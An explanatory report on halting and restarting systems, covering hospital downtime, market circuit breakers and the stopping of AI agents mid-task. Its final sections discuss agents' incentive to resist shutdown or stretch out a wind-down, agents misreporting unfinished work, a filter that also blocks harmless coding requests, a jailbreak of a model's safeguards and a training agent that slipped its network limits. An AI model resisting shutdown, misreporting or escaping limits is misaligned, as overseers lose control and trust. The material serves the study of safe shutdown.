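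The review found no other study with direct evidence of lost skill. However, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that trainees who learned with detection software later performed better colonoscopies than those trained conventionally. The study included only six doctors, so individual talent could explain much of the difference. Both results could be correct, since software that teaches a beginner what to look for might also make an expert search less carefully.

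### Preparing for downtime

Hospitals call a period without their computer systems *downtime*. Tully and colleagues note that hospitals are often poorly prepared for it and that errors become more likely. Most of the preparation is inexpensive, but hospitals have to do it while the systems still work.

Staff need blank paper forms for prescriptions and test requests, and a recent printed list of each patient's medicines and allergies. Networked printers failed in the CrowdStrike outage, so each ward should print the list every few hours or have a printer connected directly to a computer with backup power.

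The supply of forms should reflect how long an outage can last. In July 2024, the typical organisation that lost its record connection recovered it in about five hours. After a successful cyberattack, downtime averages more than 24 days, according to *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*. A plan that works for an afternoon's outage may depend on staff staying late or postponing tests, which they cannot keep doing for three weeks.

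A useful drill gives a night shift a simulated patient and measures how long staff take to deliver the right drug without the computer. It should also cover the restart, when someone has to enter the paper records before automatic prescribing checks resume. Otherwise, the software may miss a dose that a nurse gave an hour earlier.

**Staff who can do the task.** Doctors can keep in practice by doing some procedures without AI, perhaps one session in five. Patients in those sessions lose any benefit the software offers, but that benefit may be small. Recent studies in ordinary practice have cast doubt on it, according to *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. The department should track results from the unaided sessions. Norway's national register already records a convenient measure, the share of colonoscopies that find a polyp of at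 least 5 millimetres.

Results for individual doctors will be hard to interpret. If a doctor with a true detection rate of 28 per cent does 100 unaided colonoscopies, chance alone typically moves the observed rate by 4 or 5 points, almost as much as the fall in Poland. Across 650 procedures in a department, chance typically moves the department's rate by less than 2 points.

**Alarms for silent stops.** An infusion pump can sound a bedside alarm when it stops, but a risk model may stop sending alerts without anyone noticing, as happened to Ohio's grid operators when their alarm software failed in 2003. To catch this, every hour a hospital can send the model data for an invented patient with obvious signs of sepsis, and have a separate system call the technical team if no alert comes back. The test also detects a broken data feed or a hosted model that its supplier has withdrawn. The invented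 patient's alert should go only to the monitoring system, so that nurses don't learn to ignore alerts.

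## Halting and reopening financial markets

Traders can see when a falling market is nearing the level at which the exchange will halt trading. Some sell before it gets there, so a rule meant to slow a fall can speed it up.

### The kinds of halt

A *circuit breaker* is a rule that automatically halts trading when prices move too far. American exchanges have one for the whole market and one for each share. The market-wide rule compares the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, with its previous close. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which exchanges and trading firms wrote, describes the market-wide rule's three levels. The last row of the table covers single shares.

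| Trigger | Length of halt |
|---|---|
| S&P 500 down 7% | 15 minutes |
| S&P 500 down 13% | 15 minutes |
| S&P 500 down 20% | Rest of the day |
| One share leaves its price band | 5 minutes |

Each of the 15-minute halts can happen only once a day, and only before 3:25 p.m. The band for a single share is typically 5 per cent either side of its average price over the previous five minutes. Exchanges block trades outside the band and pause trading in the share if its price stays at the edge for 15 seconds. Traders can still enter and cancel orders during the pause.

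South Korea also has a narrower stop called a *sidecar*, which holds back only bulk orders from computer programs. *Buy-side circuit breaker activated on Kosdaq after sharp surge on Thursday* (Kim, 2026) describes one that delayed such buy orders for five minutes while other trading continued.

A *kill switch* cancels a single trading firm's open orders and blocks new ones, so it can stop a faulty program without closing the market to everyone else.

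### Arguments for and against halting

When many people sell at once, a price can fall simply because buyers have not arrived yet. A halt gives buyers time to notice the low price and lets traders check whether a mistaken order caused the fall. It also gives investors time to meet *margin calls*, demands for cash to cover losses on investments they bought with borrowed money.

Suppose an investor borrows $800,000 to buy $1 million of shares. If the shares fall 7 per cent, the investor loses $70,000 of their own $200,000. If the broker then demands $50,000 and the investor cannot provide it within minutes, the broker sells some of the shares, which pushes the price down further. In *Circuit breakers and market runs*, Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024) compare such spirals to a bank run.

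The main objection is that a halt only postpones the fall. Meanwhile, people with good reasons to sell have to wait, and the last price becomes out of date. Hautsch and Horvath (2017), in *How Effective are Trading Pauses?*, review this debate and include a compromise by the economist Lawrence Harris, who argued that halts can help when uninformed trading moves the price but do harm when the price is responding to real news. A circuit breaker measures only the size of the fall, so it halts trading in both cases.

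### The magnet effect

The *magnet effect* is the tendency of a circuit breaker to draw the price towards its own threshold. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, explain it with a mathematical model. An earlier version by Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) has two groups of investors who disagree about how fast a company's payouts will grow. The optimists borrow to buy extra shares. The effect then develops in five steps:

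1. Bad news pushes the price towards the threshold.
2. The optimists realise that they will be unable to sell during a halt, however bad the news gets, and might then be unable to repay their loans.
3. They sell shares now to reduce their debts.
4. The pessimists buy those shares, but only at a lower price.
5. The lower price is closer to the threshold, so the optimists have more reason to sell.

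By the time the market closes, the optimists have repaid all their debts and the price reflects only the pessimists' opinion. Suppose optimists value a share at $100 and pessimists at $90. Without a circuit breaker, the price is an average of the two, weighted by each group's wealth. If the optimists have 90 per cent of the wealth, the price is about $99, and a halt would lower it by $9. If they have 60 per cent, the price is about $96, and a halt would lower it by $6. The circuit breaker therefore increases price swings more when pessimists hold less of the wealth, which Chen and his co-authors found surprising.

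The model predicts that price swings and trading volume grow as the price approaches the threshold, and that sharp drops become more likely than sharp rises. The effect is negligible when the price is far from the threshold, and it disappears at the very end, when the price would reach the threshold with or without the rule. A tighter threshold makes the most extreme daily price ranges rarer but moderately large ones more common.

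A regulator who chooses a threshold for halting the market by counting past falls of that size will underestimate how often halts will occur, because the past prices come from a market without the rule.

The model's assumptions favour this result. In the model, everyone sees the same news, nobody places an order by mistake, and the market stays closed until the end of the period. A 15-minute halt should frighten borrowers less than a closure for the rest of the day. The model also leaves out most of the problems that halts are supposed to solve, so it is better at showing their harms than their benefits. The 2024 version concludes that the overall effect on investors' welfare can be negative or positive.

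Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* reports on trades between 2013 and 2020 in E-mini futures, contracts whose price follows the S&P 500. Price swings grew as the market approached the threshold for a halt, and they grew faster the closer it came. This matches the prediction that an approaching halt makes prices more volatile, but a market that has already fallen 6 per cent would probably be turbulent even without a halt at 7 per cent.

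### Thresholds set too close together

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016, after steep falls the year before. A 5 per cent fall in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent fall closed the market for the day.

On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index reached the first threshold and then, seven minutes after trading reopened, the second. On 7 January it reached both again, and the trading session lasted about half an hour. The authorities suspended the rule that day, after two early closures in four trading days.

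After the first halt, anyone who wanted to sell could see that a further fall of about 2 per cent would prevent them from selling until the next day. This gave them a strong reason to sell quickly, but two days of trading cannot show how far the market would have fallen without the rule.

Something similar had already happened in the United States on 27 October 1997, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 350 points, or 4.54 per cent, triggering a 30-minute trading halt. The index fell another 200 points within 24 minutes of trading resuming, and the market closed early. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, concluded that the thresholds were too low. The Dow had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945, and there was little sign in 1997 that buyers had run out. The exchanges raised the thresholds to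 10, 20 and 30 per cent the following April.

### Funds that lost touch with their contents

Pausing trading in one share can affect the price of another. An *exchange-traded fund* owns a collection of shares, and investors buy and sell the fund on an exchange. Trading firms usually keep the fund's price close to the value of those shares. When the fund is too cheap, they buy it and sell the shares it owns, which closes the gap.

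On 24 August 2015, a sharp fall at the opening set off about 1,300 trading pauses in individual securities in the United States, many of them exchange-traded funds. The market-wide halt never took effect because the S&P 500 did not fall by 7 per cent. Some funds fell much further than the shares they owned.

Suppose a fund holds equal amounts of 100 companies' shares, and exchanges have paused trading in 20 of them. If those 20 might reopen 10 per cent lower, the fund's holdings could be worth 2 per cent less than the last traded prices suggest. Trading firms normally earn a tiny fraction of a per cent by closing the gap between the fund's price and the value of its holdings, so they will not take that risk and stop buying the fund. The fund's price then falls below its permitted band, which triggers a pause, and nobody can correct the price while trading is paused. If the fund reopens at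 the wrong price, the correction can trigger another pause.

### Whether single-share pauses calm prices

The effects of a halt are hard to study because prices are usually turbulent before it as well as after, and nobody can see what the same market would have done without it. Comparing a halted share with an ordinary share on an ordinary day would make almost any halt look harmful.

To get a fairer comparison, Hautsch and Horvath compared 1,513 pauses on the Nasdaq exchange between June 2010 and June 2014 with sharp price moves in the same shares before the rule existed. Pauses tended to interrupt a fall or rise, and the orders traders placed during a pause were a good guide to the price at which the share would settle. But price swings were larger before the pause and for up to 30 minutes after it. *Bid–ask spreads*, the gaps between the best buying and selling prices, also widened, which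 made trading more expensive.

Kasahara and Yamada (2026), in *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses*, question that comparison because other things about the market may have changed between the two periods. They instead used the fact that the Tokyo Stock Exchange sets its limits in yen, not percentages. For example, a ¥30 limit is 3 per cent of a ¥1,000 share but 2 per cent of a ¥1,500 share. If both shares fall by 2.5 per cent, the exchange pauses trading only in the second, for a reason unrelated to how troubled either company is.

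With this method, they found that pauses reduced later price swings and narrowed spreads. During the pauses, other traders placed orders that countered the original price move. On 13 March 2020, for instance, Toyota's shares would have opened at ¥5,850, but a nine-minute pause brought in enough buyers to raise the opening price to ¥5,926.

Both results may be right for their own markets. The Tokyo study covers pauses in the 500 most valuable companies, mostly at the morning opening, while American pauses are more common in small shares that few people trade. In Tokyo, a pause can also end as soon as the price returns to the permitted range, and half of the opening pauses last three minutes or less. The study found a weaker benefit for volatile shares that had recently fallen, particularly when the whole market was falling. It therefore gives the weakest support for market-wide halts, which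 happen only in those conditions.

### Five seconds in May 2010

In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the Dow fell by about 9 per cent between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., and some shares traded for as little as one cent. A market-wide halt then required a fall of 10 per cent, so the exchanges did not impose one. Prices recovered after a very short pause in trading.

At about 2:45 p.m. on 6 May 2010, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) automatically paused trading in E-mini futures for five seconds after a rapid 5 per cent fall. Prices rebounded within minutes. Five seconds is too short to phone a client or raise cash, so if the pause helped, it probably did so by interrupting selling programs and giving others time to place buy orders. It was also too short for investors to worry about being unable to get out of their positions. One recovery cannot prove that the pause caused it, but it suggests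 that a halt can help even when it is too short for people to think through their decisions.

### The four halts of March 2020

The current American rule first halted the whole stock market in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. It did so four times that month, each time after the market fell 7 per cent.

| Date | Halt began | Lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
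| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts calmed the market without causing harm. The exchanges stopped more than 9,000 securities in time, and every S&P 500 stock reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. Soon after trading resumed, price swings subsided to about the level of other turbulent days that spring.

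The group included the exchanges that run the rule, so it was partly judging its own work. Its comparison also cannot separate the effect of a halt from selling that would have eased anyway. Hui Chen, an economist who helped develop the magnet-effect model, told Vereckey that he saw no obvious signs of a malfunctioning market as the thresholds approached, and that the market would probably have been fine without the halts. Li and Yao (2023), in *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, found evidence on both sides, with larger price swings and wider spreads just after the reopenings but also more buying of the shares that had fallen most.

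The Working Group also rejected the magnet effect, the theory that traders rush to sell before a halt. One reason it gave was that the index kept falling after each halt and settled at levels unrelated to 7 or 13 per cent. That does not address selling before a halt. A better test is whether falls that come close to 7 per cent usually reach it. Between the introduction of the single-share bands and the group's report, the S&P 500 fell by at least 6 per cent on five days, and on four of them the fall reached 7 per cent. Five days within two weeks of the same crisis are too few to settle the question.

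### South Korea's repeated halts in 2026

South Korea's main share index, the Kospi, has provided many more cases. Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026) gives the thresholds as falls of 8, 15 and 20 per cent. The first two halt trading for 20 minutes, followed by a 10-minute auction, and the third closes the market for the day. The index must stay below a threshold for a minute before trading stops, so that a momentary dip does not cause a halt, as with ride-through on a power grid.

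The halt on 4 March 2026 was only the seventh in the Kospi's history, according to The Korea Herald's *Kospi, Kosdaq tumble for 2nd day on Iran war jitters*. By 6 November the exchange had halted the index ten times that year, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026). The number may be 11, because two Korea Times reports, both titled *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026), each counted a different halt as the seventh of the year, one on 13 July and the other on 28 July.

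Prices did not follow a consistent pattern after these halts. On 4 March the Kospi kept falling and was down as much as 12.65 per cent. On 26 June trading stopped with the index down 8.19 per cent, and by mid-afternoon the loss had shrunk to 6.71 per cent, as The Korea Herald's *Kospi triggers circuit breaker after plunging more than 8%* reports. On 15 October the index closed down 7.57 per cent, slightly above the level that had triggered the halt.

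Korea's first threshold for halting trading requires a larger fall than the American one, but the market has still reached it about once a month. Chen advises setting thresholds according to how much a market normally moves. An 8 per cent fall is eight times the typical daily move in a market that usually moves 1 per cent, but only twice the typical move in one that moves 4 per cent. Much of the Kospi's value is in two chipmakers, Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, so bad news about one industry can halt trading in every company on the market. Korea's rule is meant for emergencies but takes effect about every month, so it needs a wider threshold or a different trigger.

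### Knight Capital and the cost of a slow stop

The problem at Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, was that it had no quick way to stop its automated trading. On 1 August 2012 it began using new trading software that its technicians had installed on only seven of eight servers. The eighth still contained an old function, which the new orders reactivated, and that server sent a flood of unintended orders.

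Knight's staff searched for the fault while the system kept trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made those servers run the old function too. The episode lasted about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute. If the loss had built up evenly, disconnecting the system after five minutes would have saved about $400 million.

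Only Knight had a fault, so a market-wide halt would have been the wrong remedy. The firm needed a kill switch and a rule for using it before anyone knew the cause. A firm can set such a switch to trip automatically when its software sends too many orders in a minute or builds up too large a position.

A kill switch stops new orders but leaves the firm with whatever it has already bought. That can be dangerous when a firm buys shares and sells futures to protect itself against a fall, because a stop between the two trades leaves it unprotected. Staff therefore need a separate, manual way to reduce the firm's positions after using the switch. Firms also need to avoid setting identical limits, because a sudden market fall could then disconnect many of them at once and remove buyers when sellers need them most.

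### Designing a halt and a reopening

The gap between thresholds matters most when the second one closes the market for the day. If the first halt comes after a fall of a and the second after a fall of b, both measured from the previous close, the further fall needed after the reopening is

g = 1 − (1 − b)/(1 − a)

For the current American rule, this is 1 − 0.87/0.93, or 6.5 per cent. The figures in the table apply if trading resumes at the price where it stopped.

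| Rule | First two thresholds | Further fall to the second | What the second one does |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1997 | 350 and 550 points | 2.7% | Closed the market early |
| China, 2016 | 5% and 7% | 2.1% | Closed the market for the day |
| United States now | 7% and 13% | 6.5% | Halts trading for 15 minutes |
| South Korea now | 8% and 15% | 7.6% | Halts trading for 20 minutes |

An exchange could also use a trigger other than the size of a fall. Chen suggests looking for direct evidence of disorderly trading. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a theoretical paper, finds that a halt triggered by the size of price swings weakens the magnet effect. Traders would find it harder to race towards such a threshold. But sudden price swings can also follow real news, and a complicated rule makes it harder for investors to know when they might be unable to sell.

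The right length for a halt depends on its purpose. American exchanges originally planned halts of one and two hours but have shortened them as their technology has improved. Hautsch and Horvath found that traders revised their orders soon after a pause in trading a single share began, so a longer pause may do little to make the price more accurate. Investors who have to borrow money to meet a margin call may need more than 15 minutes, but a long halt gives others more reason to sell before it starts.

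Restarting a market, like restarting a tripped plant, has its own risks. Exchanges usually begin with a *reopening auction*, which collects orders and matches them at a single price. Some set a *collar*, a permitted range for that price, and extend the auction if the price falls outside it. In March 2020, exchange-traded products were less likely to need another pause soon after reopening if their auction had this kind of collar. The collar may not explain the whole difference, because the products also differed between exchanges. Nasdaq has since adopted a collar.

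Exchanges also differ in which orders they accept during a halt. American exchanges generally accept both new orders and cancellations. South Korea accepts only cancellations until its auction begins, according to UA.News' *South Korea halts trading after KOSPI fell more than 8%* (2026). Nervous buyers can therefore leave before new ones can replace them, so the 10-minute auction has to attract buyers back.

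Linked markets need to stop and restart in a planned order. In March 2020 CME staff learned of each stock market halt on a conference call and then halted stock index futures by hand. This took about a minute, and traders exchanged some 4,400 contracts in the meantime. Before three of the four halts, the futures had also hit their own overnight limit of 5 per cent, so their price could not show how much further shares might fall at the opening. CME has since widened that limit to 7 per cent. It also reopens the futures five minutes before shares resume trading, which gives investors a current price to use in the auctions.

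Some linked markets are outside the exchange's control. American funds that own Korean shares can keep trading while Seoul is halted, and their prices may diverge from the value of those shares, as fund prices did in August 2015.

The Working Group recommends that important trading firms practise a halt at least once a year, including sending orders afterwards. In March 2020, the five most active firms generally accounted for a larger share of trading in the reopening auctions than in normal opening auctions. If one of them could not reconnect after a halt, the reopening auction would lose some of the buyers it was meant to bring back.

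## Stopping software agents and hosted AI models in mid-task

Stopping a software agent can leave a job half done, just as a kill switch leaves a trading firm with whatever it has already bought. An *agent* is an AI model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. It might search the web, edit files, change a database or send a payment, and it chooses each step based on the result of the last. Switching the model off does not reverse the steps it has already taken.

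### An agent halted while moving a database

Suppose an online shop's agent is moving a million customer records to a new server. It copies the records, deletes the originals and is about to check the copy when someone halts it. If the copy is missing 2,000 records, the shop has lost them, and nobody knows because the check never ran.

A different order would have made the halt harmless:

| Step | If the agent halts just after it |
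|---|---|
| Copy the records while the shop keeps using the old database | The shop carries on with the old database |
| Compare the new copy with the old one | The shop carries on with the old database |
| Add any recent changes and switch the shop to the new database | The shop uses the checked copy and has the old one as a backup |
| Delete the old copy a week later | The job is complete |

The deletion comes last, so at least one complete copy exists at every stage. After a halt, someone still has to secure the spare copy because it contains personal data.

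Halting the agent while it switches the shop to the new database can cause a different kind of harm. The agent has to block new orders briefly to keep the two databases identical. If someone halts it then, the shop loses no data but can't sell anything. The block should therefore expire after, say, two minutes, and the shop should return to the old database without any help from the agent.

### Making a task safe to interrupt

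A *transaction* is a group of changes that a database applies either completely or not at all. If the agent halts before the *commit*, the step that makes the changes permanent, the database discards them. This works well within one database but is much harder when a job takes a week or involves an airline, a hotel and a bank, because each would have to keep its records locked while it waited for the others.

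Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the *saga* for long jobs in 1987. A saga divides the job into small transactions and pairs each with a *compensating action* that reverses its effect. If the job fails after step j, the full sequence is

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

where each T is a step and each C is its compensating action. An agent that has reserved a flight and a hotel but cannot charge the customer cancels the hotel first and then the flight. Compensation does not restore the past exactly. The airline may keep a fee, and a traveller who found the hotel full has already gone elsewhere.

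An agent can also stop in the middle of a step. If it sends a supplier £500 and stops before recording the bank's reply, it may pay again after a restart. An *idempotent* step prevents this because it has the same effect whether the agent performs it once or several times. A bank can make payments idempotent by accepting each reference number only once, but the agent then has to reuse the number when it retries. A language model that writes the request again may invent a new number, so the surrounding software should assign one number to each payment and keep it for every attempt.

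A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the agent's progress. In its survey of agent programs, *MatOS* (2026) notes that several current ones keep checkpoints or a permanent log of events. But restoring a checkpoint restores only what the agent knew, which *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates from the *world state*, the changes the agent has made outside itself. If an agent returns to a checkpoint from before it sent an email, it has no memory of the email and may send it again. One remedy, a tool called ACRFence, records irreversible effects so that it can restrict what the agent retries.

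To help whoever takes over, the agent should keep a handover note listing the finished steps, the step in progress, the actions nobody should repeat, and any deadlines, such as when a reservation expires. The agent needs to update the note before and after every step, because a stop may come without warning. The person taking over should check the note against the systems themselves, since agents sometimes report finishing work they have not done.

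### Actions that nobody can undo

*Revisable by Design* calls an action irreversible if no compensating action exists or if it would cost too much. If a company sends a medical record to the wrong person, an apology doesn't undo the disclosure. Money sent to a fraudster may never be recovered, and cancelling a drug order doesn't remove a drug already in the patient's bloodstream. An agent should leave such actions until last and get a person's approval before taking them.

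Deleting a file is often reversible for a limited time. If a storage service keeps deleted files for 14 days and the agent stays switched off for 19, the deletion becomes permanent during the stop. To prevent this, someone has to know about the deadline and restore the file by hand before it passes.

The labels on an agent's tools often omit the information needed to reverse its actions. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, lets a supplier label a tool as read-only or destructive. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) points out that these labels do not specify how to reverse an action, who may do so, what it costs or how long reversal remains possible. The paper proposes a standard declaration of these details. An incorrect declaration could be worse than none, though, because the agent might take a permanent action believing that it could undo it later.

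### Research on rollback for language-model agents

*SagaLLM* (2025) applies the saga to groups of agents working together and pairs each operation with a compensating one. According to *POLAR* (2026), SagaLLM writes the compensating actions when it plans the job and runs them in reverse order after a failure. STRATUS, a system for repairing faults in cloud computing, instead has an "Undo Agent" that keeps a list of completed actions. STRATUS keeps or reverses each group of actions based on a score for how severe the cloud system's problems are.

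Another approach is to delay the actions that matter most. *Cordon* (Chen and Dong, 2026) describes a system that makes reversible changes to a shadow copy and holds outgoing actions, such as emails, in an outbox until the whole task passes its checks. A halt before that point leaves everything outside the system unchanged, but a halt while the outbox is emptying could still leave some of the emails unsent, so each one needs its own record of delivery.

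*POLAR* works earlier still, by looking for a sequence of actions that would reverse a proposed tool call and rejecting the call if it is not reversible enough. It checks the sequence against the available information about the current state but does not simulate everything the call would change, so it could miss an unexpected side effect.

*Agentic Transaction* (2026) checks the agent's work after each cycle of exploring and acting. An execution error, a large enough change in confidence or a poor review by the model triggers another attempt, up to a fixed limit. Retrying is reasonable for a calculation, but it risks making a payment twice if the first attempt went through.

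There are many designs for these methods but limited evidence that they work. Chen and Dong report that Cordon reduces failures with irreversible effects and still completes harmless tasks, while modestly increasing delays and approvals. But they built the system themselves, and a fair test of a stop function would also need to halt agents at random moments and count how many tasks end in a harmful state. Better models may not solve the problem on their own. *MatOS* cites a study by Rabanser and colleagues, who found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

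These designs mostly recover from mistakes they detect while still running. Stopping them from outside may also switch off the software that would have undone their work, as the tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi disabled the cooling that the stopped reactors needed. If an undo agent runs on the same hosted model as the agent it supervises, shutting down the model stops both. Ordinary programs written in advance and running on another computer can carry out compensating actions without a model.

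### Doing nothing as the safe default

Some researchers have tried to give agents a general reason to avoid damage by penalising side effects. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed a measure called *relative reachability*, which compares the situations the agent can still bring about with those it could have brought about from a baseline. In simplified form, the penalty is

D = average over all states s of max[0, R(b, s) − R(a, s)]

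where a is the actual state, b is the baseline state, and R is how easily the agent can get from one state to another, from 0 (impossible) to 1 (immediately). An agent that deletes the only copy of a database can no longer reach any state in which the shop has its records, so it receives a large penalty.

The baseline is usually what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Krakovna and colleagues note that this is a bad baseline for a moving car, which will crash if its driver does nothing. Almost any other outcome looks harmless compared with a crash, so the penalty no longer discourages real damage.

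The choice of baseline also determines whether the measure counts the harm from a stop. One version compares each action with doing nothing from that moment on. Halting matches that baseline, so it gets no penalty even if it leaves the shop unable to take orders. If the baseline is a world where the agent never started the job, the measure does count the blocked orders, because the shop would have been open. A prepared fallback, such as pulling over or switching back to the old database, would be a better baseline than either. But a designer has to work out that fallback for each task, so the general measure does not replace a hazard analysis.

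### What a shutdown-accepting agent should do

An agent that scores points for finishing its task has a reason to resist being stopped, because it can't score any more once it stops. *Corrigibility* (2015), by Nate Soares and colleagues, proposes that an agent should instead tolerate or help its programmers' attempts to correct it or shut it down, and should not deceive or manipulate them. It should repair its safety measures, or at least tell its programmers when they break. When it changes itself or creates other agents, it should preserve the programmers' ability to shut it down.

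One proposal in the paper gives the agent two scoring rules, U_N for normal work and U_S for shutting down. If someone presses the shutdown button, the agent scores

U_S + θ, where θ = E(U_N) − E(U_S)

E(U_N) is the score the agent expects if nobody presses the button, and E(U_S) is the score it expects for shutting down if somebody does. If finishing is worth 10 points and shutting down is worth 2, θ is 8. The agent then expects 10 points whether or not the button is pressed, so it gains nothing by preventing or causing the press.

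That indifference also removes the agent's reason to prepare for a stop. In an example with invented scores, deleting the old database early saves some storage and raises the score for finishing from 10 to 10.1. If someone halts the agent before the check, the shop loses its records and the shutdown score is −50. The correction θ then rises to 60.1, which brings the total back to 10.1. The agent expects 10.1 from the dangerous order and 10 from the safe one, so it chooses the dangerous order however likely a halt is.

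Soares and colleagues wanted agents to shut down safely, but they focused on the agent's incentives and left the details of a good shutdown to whoever writes U_S. They concluded that none of their proposals met all the requirements. For the database, a practical solution is to fix the order of steps in ordinary software that the agent can't change.

### Letting an agent tidy up

Letting an agent tidy up before it stops may avoid a mess, but it also gives the agent a reason to delay. If its training rewarded it for completing tasks, it can earn that reward by treating the remaining work as part of the tidying. The agent in the database example could justify completing the move as the tidiest way to end it. Sometimes that would be correct, and the person trying to stop the agent could not easily tell when.

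The usual compromise is a short, fixed wind-down, which software outside the agent controls:

1. The controller gives the agent no new work and withdraws every permission that it does not need for cleaning up.
2. The agent has a fixed time, perhaps 60 seconds, to finish or reverse its current step, release anything it has locked and update the handover note.
3. When the time runs out, the controller ends the program and cancels its passwords, whether or not it has finished.

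An authorised person must be able to cut the wind-down short at any moment. The agent may explain why it needs longer, but it should not decide whether it gets more time. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) uses a similar division of authority for a different purpose. Its agent can ask to return to an earlier point in a task and give a reason, but it can't choose the point, and a separate reviewer decides whether to allow the return.

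A fixed time limit will sometimes be too short. Cancelling 500 bookings may take an hour, and the deadline may fall in the middle of a cancellation. Compensating actions therefore need to be idempotent, so that another program can safely repeat them.

A sixty-second wind-down can also be too long, because a misbehaving agent that sends ten requests a second can send 600 more before it stops. If staff suspect the agent or an intruder of causing the problem, they should skip the wind-down and leave the cleanup to a separate program. They may not know the cause when they press the button, so designers should design tasks to survive an immediate stop and use the wind-down only to reduce the cleanup.

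### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A *hosted model* runs on its supplier's computers, and customers send it requests over the internet. Withdrawing one is a common-cause stop for every service that depends on it. This happened in June 2026 to two models from the American company Anthropic. Fable 5 was on general release, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected cybersecurity partners.

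| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. Eastern time | It receives a US government order to cut off all foreign nationals, and disables both models for everyone |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |

The order was a Commerce Department export control that covered even Anthropic's non-citizen employees, Fortune (2026) reported. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to NDTV's *90 Minutes To Shutdown*. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off American users too because it could not reliably check nationality in real time. A supplier that can suspend a model by country, customer or type of use can obey a narrow order without stopping the model worldwide, but it has to build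 those controls beforehand.

The documented effects on users are modest:

- Requests to Fable 5 through Netlify, a web hosting company, failed. Pingoru's *Netlify incident* (2026) lists the incident as resolved after two days, but the model stayed unavailable for another two weeks.
- Amazon's cloud service withdrew both models in all regions at Anthropic's request, according to IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). Other models, including Anthropic's older Opus 4.8, kept working.
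- A medical AI laboratory at Ashoka University in India abandoned a planned evaluation of Fable 5 and went back to Opus 4.8, its group lead told Mint's *Indian AI startups confront new risks after Anthropic pulls Fable 5*.
- Customers who had upgraded after 9 June could cancel by 20 June for a partial refund, according to Happy Mag's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown sparks backlash just four days after launch*.

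None of these accounts describes an injury, a failed critical service or an agent's task left half finished. One likely reason is that the model had been public for only three days, so few businesses could have come to depend on it. The loss of a model that had been in use for a year might have done far more damage.

Stan (2026) reported in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* that about 100 cybersecurity experts claimed the withdrawal disarmed defenders. The claim is most plausible for the partners who lost Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better than any other model at finding software flaws. It is weaker for Fable 5. The government acted after Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify vulnerabilities, but Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same ones.

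That finding also suggests that letting running tasks wind down would have added little danger. But it comes from a company with a commercial interest in the answer, and the government did not have those results when it gave the order. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern, which left customers unable to judge how long the stop might last.

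Fable 5 returned with a stricter filter, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests. When the filter blocks a request, the software tells the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8 instead, so a user whose request is wrongly blocked still gets an answer, though a weaker one. Customers can prepare for a model's complete withdrawal by testing their service with a second model, preferably from another supplier. An agent should change models only at a checkpoint, because the new model may misinterpret an unfinished step.

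### OpenAI's pause of tool use

In September 2026 OpenAI paused some of its work after failing to stop an agent promptly. On 20 September an agent in training, which was supposed to have no access to the live internet, found a gap in the network controls and used it to question an outside chatbot. The training run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff were unsure whether it was supposed to. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). That delay was about 150 times as long as a 60-second wind-down, so a clear rule for who can stop a run, and on what evidence, would have saved more time than a faster shutdown.

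Five days later, OpenAI announced that it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. *Inference* means running a trained model. Exame's *OpenAI pausa treinamento de modelo avançado após 'fuga' de agentes* (2026) notes that the company did not say how long the pause would last or which other models it covered. A pause limited to tool use would prevent a model from acting on other systems but let it keep answering questions, so it would still be useful to people who only need answers. It would still halt any agent in the middle of a job.

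None of the press accounts mentions a customer who lost a service because of the September pause. Much of the paused work was internal, so the pause may have mainly harmed OpenAI itself.

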